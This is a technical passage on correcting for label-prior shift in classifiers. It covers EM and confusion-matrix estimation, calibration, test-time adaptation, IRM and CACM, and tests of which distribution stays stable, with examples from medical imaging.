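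1. Update each posterior: p^s(y | x_k) = (π^s(y) / P(y)) · P(y | x_k) / Σ_j (π^s(j) / P(j)) · P(j | x_k).
2. Average the posteriors to get a new prior: π^(s+1)(y) = (1/N) · Σ_k p^s(y | x_k).

Neither step requires a model of the features, which would be hard to build for images such as X-rays. The final posteriors are also the corrected predictions.

Suppose again that the training classes were balanced and X1 is +1 in 65% of the new cases. The original posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first average is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575. Using 0.575 as the prior raises the posteriors to 0.802 and 0.311, and their average is 0.630. The next two rounds give 0.671 and 0.700, and the estimates converge to 0.8, the same answer the confusion matrix gave.

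Alexandari and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood that EM maximizes is concave. EM therefore cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum, and any standard convex optimizer can replace it.

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM relies on the predicted probabilities being correct in the training environment. In the example above, if an overconfident classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for the two values of X1 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, EM converges to 0.69 instead of 0.8 because it attributes too few predictions to error. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) derives the error for a similar two-class example and shows that it is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the prior shift.

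Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's outputs by one constant T, but Alexandari and colleagues found that the average predictions could still differ from the class frequencies. They therefore add a constant b_i for each class:

P(Y = i | x) ∝ exp( z_i(x) / T + b_i ),

where z_i(x) is the network's original output for class i. They fit T and the b_i on labelled data that they held out from training. They also set P(y) in the EM steps to the average predicted probability of each class on these data. If P(y) came from label counts that disagreed with the predictions, EM would report a shift even when the class frequencies had not changed.

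Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on several image datasets after artificially changing the class frequencies. The table shows the median squared error in the weights w(y) for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, under a severe shift with 8,000 unlabelled examples. The confusion-matrix methods here average predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted labels, and the regularized version pulls the weights towards 1.

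| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.00092 | 0.00091 | 0.00104 |
| Regularized confusion matrix | 0.00090 | 0.00090 | 0.00093 |

EM generally went from the worst method to the best once the calibration included class constants. In one exception, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularized confusion matrix was slightly better than EM under a mild shift with 10,000 examples, even after the same calibration.

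Better estimates of the weights don't always improve predictions much. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, calibration with class constants made EM's estimation error 36 times smaller, but the gain in accuracy from EM rose only from 5.3 to 5.8 percentage points. Calibration mattered more for grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. When the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration and 4.6 points with it.

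Garg and colleagues explain why EM can outperform inverting the confusion matrix. They prove that EM converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities, is invertible. They also show that building a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, since it replaces every prediction of a class with the same average probabilities. When they gave maximum likelihood these crude probabilities, it did about as well as inverting the matrix. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. They conclude that the advantage comes from the detail in the predictions, and that the choice between likelihood and matrix inversion matters little.

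Suppose half of the patients take a test that is 95% accurate and the other half take one that is 55% accurate. Pooling all the patients in one confusion matrix treats every result as 75% accurate. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to the better test, and at a prior of 0.8 it needs fewer than half as many patients as the confusion matrix method for the same precision. These comparisons are several years old, and researchers continue to develop new estimators, as in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

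### Keeping the spurious feature

If unlabelled data can reveal the new class prior, they might also reveal how a spurious feature now relates to the label. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue that a learner that can detect this relationship should keep the feature. They start from medical diagnosis, where a positive test is weaker evidence of disease for a patient from a group in which the disease is rare. If a chest X-ray reveals the patient's sex, and the disease is more common in one sex at a particular hospital, an invariant predictor discards useful information.

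Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation, treats the label y and the spurious attribute z as a single combined label (y, z). It assumes that the distribution of the features given both y and z never changes. A change in the association between y and z is then a label-prior shift in the pair, and the correction takes the usual form:

Q(y, z | x) ∝ [P(y, z | x) / P(y, z)] · Q(y, z).

The learner trains a classifier to predict pairs (y, z), such as "effusion, female", on data that record both. It calibrates the classifier and runs EM on the unlabelled data to estimate Q(y, z). It uses this estimate to correct the classifier's probabilities, then sums them over z to predict y. Unlike ACTIR, which adapts using a few labelled examples, the method needs no labels from the new environment.

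The two-bit model shows how unlabelled data can reveal a reversed association. Let X2 be the attribute, and suppose that π = 0.5 and β = 0.9 in the new environment. Among cases with X2 = +1, only 30% have X1 = +1. The confusion-matrix formula gives the probability of a positive label in this group as (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.1. The adapted classifier therefore predicts the opposite of X2 and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for X1 alone. Detecting the reversal requires a stable feature, here X1, to compare with X2.

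Sun and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST and on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The CheXpert task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the attribute was the patient's sex. They trained each model on data with a strong association between the label and the attribute, then tested it in 21 environments where the association ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

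The results were similar on both datasets. Ordinarily trained models got steadily worse as the association between label and attribute moved away from its training value, while invariant models performed about equally well at every value. The adapted models matched the invariant ones when the label and attribute were unrelated, and did better when the association was strong in either direction. Their performance was closer to that of a version given the true pair frequencies when they had 512 unlabelled examples than when they had 64.

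These conditions were favourable because the experiments varied only the pair frequencies and the attribute, sex, was easy to recognize. A simple classifier identified sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion.

Sun and colleagues also used four standard benchmarks in which the pair frequencies changed less or in less convenient ways. The table shows average accuracy:

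| Dataset | Largest pair, training → test | Ordinary training | Balanced subsampling | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

Adaptation was clearly better than ordinary training only on Waterbirds, where the pair frequencies changed most. On CivilComments the most common pair became even more common, which favoured the ordinary model. On all four datasets, adaptation still beat balanced subsampling, which trains on equal numbers of every pair.

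A higher average can also hide serious errors on rare groups. Sun and colleagues report in their supplement that adaptation reduced accuracy on the worst-served CelebA group from 84.7% to 51.3% when models were chosen for worst-group performance. This is predictable because using the true frequencies makes a classifier less likely to predict a rare pair. Sun and colleagues recommend the unadapted version, which assumes that all pairs are equally common, when worst-group accuracy matters most. They also acknowledge that using an attribute such as sex may be unacceptable or forbidden, whatever its effect on accuracy.

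The method needs the attribute to be recorded for some training examples, but not all. When Sun and colleagues replaced the recorded attribute with predictions in about 94% of the training examples, average accuracy fell by less than one point on three benchmarks and by 4.7 points on CivilComments.

The assumption about fixed features is harder to relax. Wang and Veitch base their retinal screening example on a deployment in 11 clinics in Thailand, where the lighting, the condition of the cameras and the use of dilating eye drops all varied. Including every such factor in z would make the assumption more plausible, but the number of pairs would grow quickly, and many would be too rare to estimate.

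### Separating what changes from what stays the same

Correcting the class prior is not enough if the causes of the label also change or come to affect it differently. Goddard and Xiang address this broader problem with a condition they call environment-label separation. It requires that, for some set of features X_S, the posterior has the form

P_e(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y( x, ψ_e(x) ).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so a learner can estimate it from labelled training data. The function ψ_e varies between environments but does not depend on the label, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled test features alone.

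Goddard and Xiang construct these functions from the stable effect X_C introduced earlier, whose average among examples with label y and X_S = x, written g_y(x), is the same in every environment. With two classes, numbered 1 and 2, the overall average of X_C at x is a mixture of g_1(x) and g_2(x). In matrix form,

( E_e[X_C | X_S = x], 1 )ᵀ = V(x) · ( P_e(Y = 1 | X_S = x), P_e(Y = 2 | X_S = x) )ᵀ,

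where the first row of V(x) is (g_1(x), g_2(x)) and the second is (1, 1). The second row ensures that the two probabilities sum to 1. Inverting V(x) gives

P_e(Y = 1 | X_S = x) = ( E_e[X_C | X_S = x] − g_2(x) ) / ( g_1(x) − g_2(x) ).

This is the confusion-matrix formula applied separately at each value of x. If X_S is empty and X_C records whether a classifier predicts positive, the two formulas are identical. Because the calculation is local, the posterior can rise for some patients and fall for others. But the learner must estimate an average at every x, and the estimate becomes unstable wherever g_1(x) and g_2(x) are close.

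Goddard and Xiang prove that the construction works under the following conditions:

- The label is a direct cause of X_C, and neither the mechanism that produces X_C nor its noise changes between environments.
- X_S contains all the other direct causes of X_C and nothing that the label influences.
- V(x) is invertible, which with two classes means that g_1(x) and g_2(x) differ.

A hidden cause of the label is harmless unless it also directly influences X_C. The second condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-bit model, for instance, the label influences both X1 and X2, but X_C can still be X1 and X_S can be X2 because the average of X1 given the label does not depend on X2.

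The resulting classifier uses X_C only through its averages and predicts each case from X_S alone. A patient's own blood test would therefore help estimate how common the disease is among similar patients, but not directly affect that patient's diagnosis. If the whole distribution of X_C given X_S and the label is stable, the learner could use Bayes' rule to include each case's own X_C in its prediction.

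In Goddard and Xiang's simulations, the coefficients linking the causes to the label are positive in training and almost always negative in the test environment. Adjusting the overall class prior could not correct for this change, so their method's high accuracy there is good evidence that the broader approach can be useful when its assumptions hold.

Goddard and Xiang's light-tunnel experiment, which uses a device called a Causal Chamber, is closer to ordinary label-prior shift. They took 1,000 measurements from each of three brightness ranges, trained on two ranges and tested on the third, and repeated each comparison 1,000 times with random subsets of 750 measurements. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network had average accuracies of at most about 50% when the test range was low or high brightness, and about 25% when it was medium, which is worse than guessing among the three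 levels. Goddard and Xiang's method did best in all three cases, but it was the only one that used the unlabelled test data, so the experiment is stronger evidence for adapting to the test data than for their particular method.

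## Finding out which distribution is stable

Reweighting, within-class matching and prior correction all rely on a stable P(X | Y), whereas unweighted IRM relies on a stable P(Y | X). Choosing the wrong method can remove the feature a robust predictor needs. A difference in class frequencies does not show which distribution is stable, because a change in the causes of the label also changes how common the label is. With labelled data from several environments, a researcher can directly compare each distribution across them.

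### Comparing the two distributions

For a candidate feature φ, the comparison has three steps:

1. Compare the class priors P_e(Y). If they are equal, the other two steps may be unable to separate the causal directions.
2. Compare P_e(φ | Y). Among examples with the same label, does the feature have the same distribution in every environment?
3. Compare P_e(Y | φ). Among examples with the same feature value, is each label equally common in every environment?

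The table applies these steps to X1 from the two-bit model in two pairs of hospitals. In the first pair, X1 is a symptom that the disease causes, and the disease rates are 70% and 30%. In the second pair, X1 is a risk factor that causes the disease. It is present in 90% of patients at one hospital and 10% at the other, which again produces disease rates of 70% and 30%.

| | Disease causes X1: hospital A | Disease causes X1: hospital B | X1 causes disease: hospital C | X1 causes disease: hospital D |
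|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = +1) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| P(X1 = +1) given Y = +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| P(X1 = +1) given Y = −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| P(Y = +1) given X1 = +1 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(Y = +1) given X1 = −1 | 0.438 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two pairs of hospitals have the same class priors, but A and B share the distribution of X1 within each class, P(X1 | Y), while C and D share the posterior, P(Y | X1). If neither distribution were stable, X1 might be spurious, or its mechanism and the class prior might both have changed. If both were stable despite different priors, X1 would have to separate the classes perfectly.

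The comparison can also be made with a single number, the difference in log-odds of disease between two hospitals for patients with the same value of X1. This difference is 1.69 between A and B, which equals the difference in prior log-odds, and 0 between C and D. A model with a free intercept for each environment estimates it during training. An estimate with a margin of error is more informative than a significance test, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small.

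With 100 labelled patients from each hospital, the standard error is about 0.36 for the first pair and 0.54 for the second, which is usually small enough to distinguish 1.69 from 0. If the disease rates were 55% and 45%, label-prior shift would produce a difference of only 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.33. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would require about 520 patients per hospital.

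If both hospitals have a disease rate of 50%, no sample, however large, can show which distribution is stable. As in the balanced two-bit model, X1 and the disease have the same joint distribution at both hospitals, whichever way causation runs. This depends on X1 being binary, since the distribution of a feature with more possible values can still differ between hospitals within a class when the priors are equal.

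Arjovsky and colleagues predict that within-class matching, unlike IRM, would fail on Colored MNIST if the mix of digits changed between environments. The prediction is right for their data because they generate the label from the digit. But the published environments have the same mix of digits, so the benchmark does not test the prediction.

### When the feature is learned

Using a neural network's features complicates the comparison, because training may have made one of the distributions look stable. A network trained with a within-class penalty tends to look stable in step 2 on its training data, and one trained with IRM tends to look stable in step 3. A fairer test uses labelled examples held out from training and features from a network trained without either penalty.

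Whether a test finds a stable feature also depends on the choice of coordinates. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, point out that a network's features can be transformed invertibly without changing any prediction if the classifier undoes the transformation. For example, a network could store X1 · X2 and X2 instead of X1 and X2. Both stored features are unstable, because X2 changes with β and the mean of X1 · X2 within each class falls from 0.4 to 0.3 when β goes from 0.1 to 0.2. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that nothing is stable, although the network can recover X1 by multiplying them.

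Matching distributions within classes does not test interventions, so Cheng and Li overwrite one segment of the representation with values from other examples and check whether correct predictions become wrong. This test measures how much the classifier relies on that segment, but it does not show how the label arose.

Even a perfect comparison covers only the environments it includes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that no amount of training data can show by itself that a feature will remain stable in a new environment. Real data may also contain no stable features. In an experiment on gene expression with many hidden common causes, their invariance test accepted no set of genes.

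### Labels made by annotators

Background knowledge about causal direction can help when data are scarce, but the direction is often disputed when people wrote the labels. In the closing dialogue of the IRM paper, one student rejects Schölkopf's anticausal account of digit recognition because annotators produced the labels by looking at the pixels. The complete chain is

intention → pixels → annotation.

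The student adds that datasets often use several annotators to make the label nearly deterministic. If annotators everywhere follow the same rule, P(Y | X) stays the same even if the digit frequencies change. The other student concludes that this may explain why ordinary training does well on annotated data.

This argument works for the whole image, but not for every representation of it. Suppose the annotators always recover the intended digit, but a network detects only one pen stroke, which matches the label 75% of the time. If the digit's frequency falls from 70% to 30%, the probability of the label given the stroke falls from 0.875 to 0.563, the same drop as between hospitals A and B. The distribution of the stroke given the label doesn't change, because the label always equals the intention. The task therefore behaves like an anticausal one for this feature, even though the pixels cause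 the annotation. A stable P(Y | X) helps IRM only if the representation keeps nearly everything that the annotators used.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest testing causal direction by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the biopsy result is anticausal. But the edit could change a dermatologist's visual rating of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", so predicting the rating is causal. Predicting a hand-drawn outline of a brain tumour is also causal, because editing the image could change the outline.

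Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. A report seems to be a response to the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives predicting labels from medical images as an example of a causal problem, without distinguishing between kinds of label. Researchers need to know how each label was made, because "medical imaging" is too broad a category to determine the causal direction.

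### How sampling changes the answer

How researchers select their data can matter more than causal direction. In a case-control study, they choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit. This changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y), so it creates a label-prior shift even when the features cause the label.

Suppose that 20% of a population smokes, and that a cancer affects 1% of smokers and 0.1% of non-smokers. About 71% of people with the cancer smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. A study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without the cancer will find it in 78% of its smokers and 26% of its non-smokers. The odds of cancer are still about ten times as high for smokers, so only the intercept of a logistic regression changes. Weighting by class or adjusting the intercept is therefore the right correction, even though smoking causes cancer.

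Selection by features has the opposite effect. Castro and colleagues note that doctors usually order a biopsy only when a skin lesion looks suspicious. Suppose half of all lesions are cancerous and a visible sign matches the diagnosis 75% of the time. If a clinic biopsies every lesion with the sign and a random 10% of the others, the sign's frequency rises from 75% to 97% among biopsied cancers and from 25% to 77% among biopsied harmless lesions. The chance of cancer given the sign stays at 75%. Two clinics that select lesions for biopsy differently would therefore appear to differ by covariate shift, even though the cancer causes the sign.

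Selection can also hide a stable mechanism. If hospitals C and D each recruited equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, their class priors would match, but the posterior would become unstable, just as it does under class weighting. Weighting patients by the inverse of their chance of recruitment would restore the stable posterior, but only if the hospitals had recorded the recruitment rates. Equal class frequencies in a curated dataset therefore do not prove that the underlying populations are alike.

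### Causes and effects together

Many problems use both causes and effects of the label. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, study disease prediction from risk factors X_C and symptoms X_E. They assume that populations differ only in their risk factors, and that risk factors affect symptoms only through the disease:

P_e(X_C, Y, X_E) = P_e(X_C) · P(Y | X_C) · P(X_E | Y).

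A change in the risk factors also changes the frequency of the disease and of its symptoms. The result of the comparison then depends on which features the researcher examines:

| Features | Distribution within classes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Changes | Stable |
| Symptoms | Stable | Changes |
| Both | Changes | Stable |

For example, suppose hospitals C and D also record a symptom that matches the disease 75% of the time. The symptom alone violates IRM's constraint, because the probability of disease when it is present is 0.875 at C and 0.563 at D. The symptom and the risk factor together satisfy the constraint, because at both hospitals the probability of disease is 0.9 when both are present, 0.5 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is. Cross-entropy is 0.562 with the risk factor alone and 0.463 with both features. A researcher who tested only the symptom would diagnose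 label-prior shift and might weight the classes, which would make the combined posterior unstable.

An epidemic, by contrast, can shift P(Y) and P(X | Y) together. Suppose it triples the odds of disease at every level of the risk factor in hospital C. The disease rate rises from 70% to 86%, and the distribution of the risk factor among sick patients changes too, but the distribution of symptoms within each class stays the same. Every patient's log-odds rise by log 3, or 1.10, while the prior log-odds rise by only 0.97. An intercept calculated from the class counts would therefore be slightly wrong, but a freely learned one would be right.

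Von Kügelgen and colleagues' approach also provides a partial check without new labels. They model the disease and symptoms given the risk factors, then sum over the disease to predict how often each symptom should occur at each level of risk. In hospital C, the symptom should occur in 62.5% of patients with the risk factor, but the epidemic raises this to 70%. A mismatch shows that some mechanism has changed, but a change in the symptoms the disease produces could equally cause one. The method assumes researchers already know which features are causes and which are effects.

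### Why no single constraint suits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a general result about the choice of constraint. In their main model, stable features X_C cause the label, and a recorded attribute A, such as the colour of a digit, is spurious. The independence that X_C satisfies depends on why A is associated with the label:

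| Relation between A and Y | Independence that holds |
|---|---|
| None | X_C ⟂ A, with or without conditioning on Y |
| Y causes A | X_C ⟂ A given Y |
| A hidden variable causes both | X_C ⟂ A without conditioning on Y |
| Selection into the data | X_C ⟂ A given Y |

When Y causes A, information passes from X_C through the label to A, and fixing the label blocks it. If a hidden variable causes both Y and A instead, fixing the label creates an association between X_C and A. Suppose smoking and a hidden genetic trait both cause a disease, and the trait also affects eye colour. Smoking and eye colour are unrelated in the population. But among sick patients, non-smokers are more likely to have the trait, since something other than smoking must have caused their disease, so smoking and eye colour are related in this group.

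No single independence constraint is therefore correct in all four cases. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any method with one fixed constraint will fail on some dataset, even with only one spurious attribute. This includes IRM, marginal matching and within-class matching. Their theorem concerns changes in P(A | Y), not label-prior shift, but the hospital example leads to the same conclusion for changing priors, because hospitals A and B require within-class matching while C and D require posterior invariance.

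The CACM method requires the user to specify how each attribute relates to the label, then applies the matching constraint. The table compares test accuracy on MNIST digits and on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys. Colour and lighting depend on the label, while rotation and viewing angle do not.

| Method | MNIST, colour | MNIST, rotation | NORB, lighting | NORB, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
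| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 65.5% | 78.6% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.7% | 75.7% |
| Marginal matching | 29.7% | 62.2% | 66.6% | 76.7% |
| Within-class matching | 29.4% | 62.3% | 65.8% | 76.9% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 85.4% | 80.5% |

CACM had an advantage on the colour and lighting tasks because it used the recorded attribute, while the other methods compared only environments. All methods used validation data that resembled the test environment. A fairer comparison applies different constraints to the same lighting information. Accuracy was 72.7% when features had to be independent of lighting overall, 79.7% when independent of it within each class, and 85.4% when independent of it within each class and environment.

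The gain from separating the environments fits the causal structure, because each NORB environment contains different toys and the stable features therefore differ between environments. On MNIST, where every environment has the same mix of digits, separating the environments raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

Kaur and colleagues show that a series of independence tests can identify the relation between A and Y from data if all attributes are recorded, all those associated with the label share one type of relation, and the stable features do not vary with the environment. If the stable features do vary with the environment, the data cannot distinguish between causal, confounded and selected relations, so the user must specify which one holds. They consider this practical because it requires much less knowledge than the full causal graph. A mistake need not be disastrous. On a NORB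 task with both lighting and angle shifts, swapping the roles of the two attributes reduced CACM's accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, which was still about as good as the best competing method.

### Identifying shifts in medical images

Hospitals often need to identify a shift before new labels are available. Under label-prior shift, the new feature distribution must be a mixture of the old class distributions with only the proportions changed, which constrains the features jointly. In the two-bit model, if X1 = +1 in 65% of new cases, the implied prior is 0.8. With β = 0.1, X2 should then be +1 in 74% of cases. If it is +1 in only 26%, something other than the prior has changed, but we can't tell from the mismatch whether X1 or X2 is responsible. With X1 alone, any frequency between 25% and 75% fits a label-prior shift, so we can't use a frequency in that range to check whether something else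 changed.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, apply this idea to chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Their procedure first checks for any difference between a labelled reference set and the new images. It compares the outputs of the diagnostic model, as well as features from a self-supervised encoder, which is a network trained on images without labels. If it finds a difference, it continues as follows:

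1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the diagnostic model's predictions.
2. Resample the reference images to have those frequencies.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the shift to prevalence.
4. If a difference remains, check the diagnostic outputs. If they differed before resampling but not after, diagnose a mixed shift, and otherwise a covariate shift.

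Step 2 keeps the images within each class the same, so the procedure tests whether P(X | Y) is stable. Roschewitz and colleagues formally define prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) fixed, but by Bayes' rule this definition fits their method only when the classes are perfectly separable.

The evaluation used five public datasets and repeated each test 200 times, with reference sets of 1,000 to 2,000 images for X-rays and retinal photographs. The new samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 images. Different comparisons detected different shifts. Comparing diagnostic outputs worked best for changes in disease frequency, but it detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in the X-ray data. In samples of 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while every feature comparison except one with an untrained encoder detected at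 least 80%. A test that finds no shift may therefore have missed one that the chosen representation doesn't capture.

Roschewitz and colleagues report that the procedure distinguishes prevalence, covariate and mixed shifts accurately. But they created the prevalence shifts by resampling images by label, as in a case-control study, which guarantees that P(X | Y) stays fixed. The experiments show that the method can recognize label-prior shift when it occurs, but not how often real differences in prevalence between hospitals leave P(X | Y) unchanged.

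The procedure has two further weaknesses. The estimate in step 1 assumes stable features, so a new scanner could distort it. Because step 3 treats a non-significant difference as evidence for a prevalence shift, a covariate shift could go undetected in a small sample. A few labels from the new hospital would help with both problems.

### A few labels from the new environment

Kostin and colleagues study how much such labels help in linear regression. In one example, X1 and X2 cause the label, and X3 and X4 are effects of it. All noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, external changes add t to X1, X2 and X3, while the mechanism behind X4 stays the same. The average label therefore changes because its causes do, and one of its effects changes for a separate reason. The expected squared errors of models trained on the old data are:

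| Features | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect X4 | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

If t is below about 1.22, the model with all four features is best, even though one of them is unstable. For larger t, the second model is best.

If the training environments differ only in X1, any feature set that contains X1, including the full set of four, gives the same regression in every environment. IRM and V-REx therefore choose the same model as ordinary training, and its error grows without limit as t increases. Better optimization would not help, because these training data contain no sign that X3 is unstable.

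Labels from the new environment can reveal the problem. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed to choose between two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. With fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better model. Large shifts take fewer labels to detect because they make the errors of stable and unstable models very different. In simulations of this example, four labels were too few to rule out the bad models at moderate values of t, but eight gave a much lower error. These results are for squared error in linear models, so the exact numbers do not carry over to image classification.

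### Does label-prior shift explain IRM's weak benchmark results?

Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training environments are usually not enough to identify the stable features, and that a predictor restricted to stable features may be too weak in a particular new environment. Kaur and colleagues add that each method's constraint suits only some shifts. None of these explanations depends on changing class priors.

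Class frequencies differ between environments in some benchmarks, including the VLCS photographs and the digit collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Label-prior shift could therefore contribute to IRM's weak results, but no experiment by Kostin and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues, or Jiang and Veitch isolates its effect.

A direct test would train IRM twice on the same images with equal sample sizes, once with class frequencies that differ between environments and once with equal frequencies. Tachet des Combes and colleagues changed class frequencies in this way for marginal matching, and Wang and Veitch compared weighted and unweighted IRM on the artificial two-bit data. On a real benchmark, the experiment would be most informative for labels with a known causal direction, such as biopsy results, because equalizing class frequencies could harm IRM if the features cause the label.
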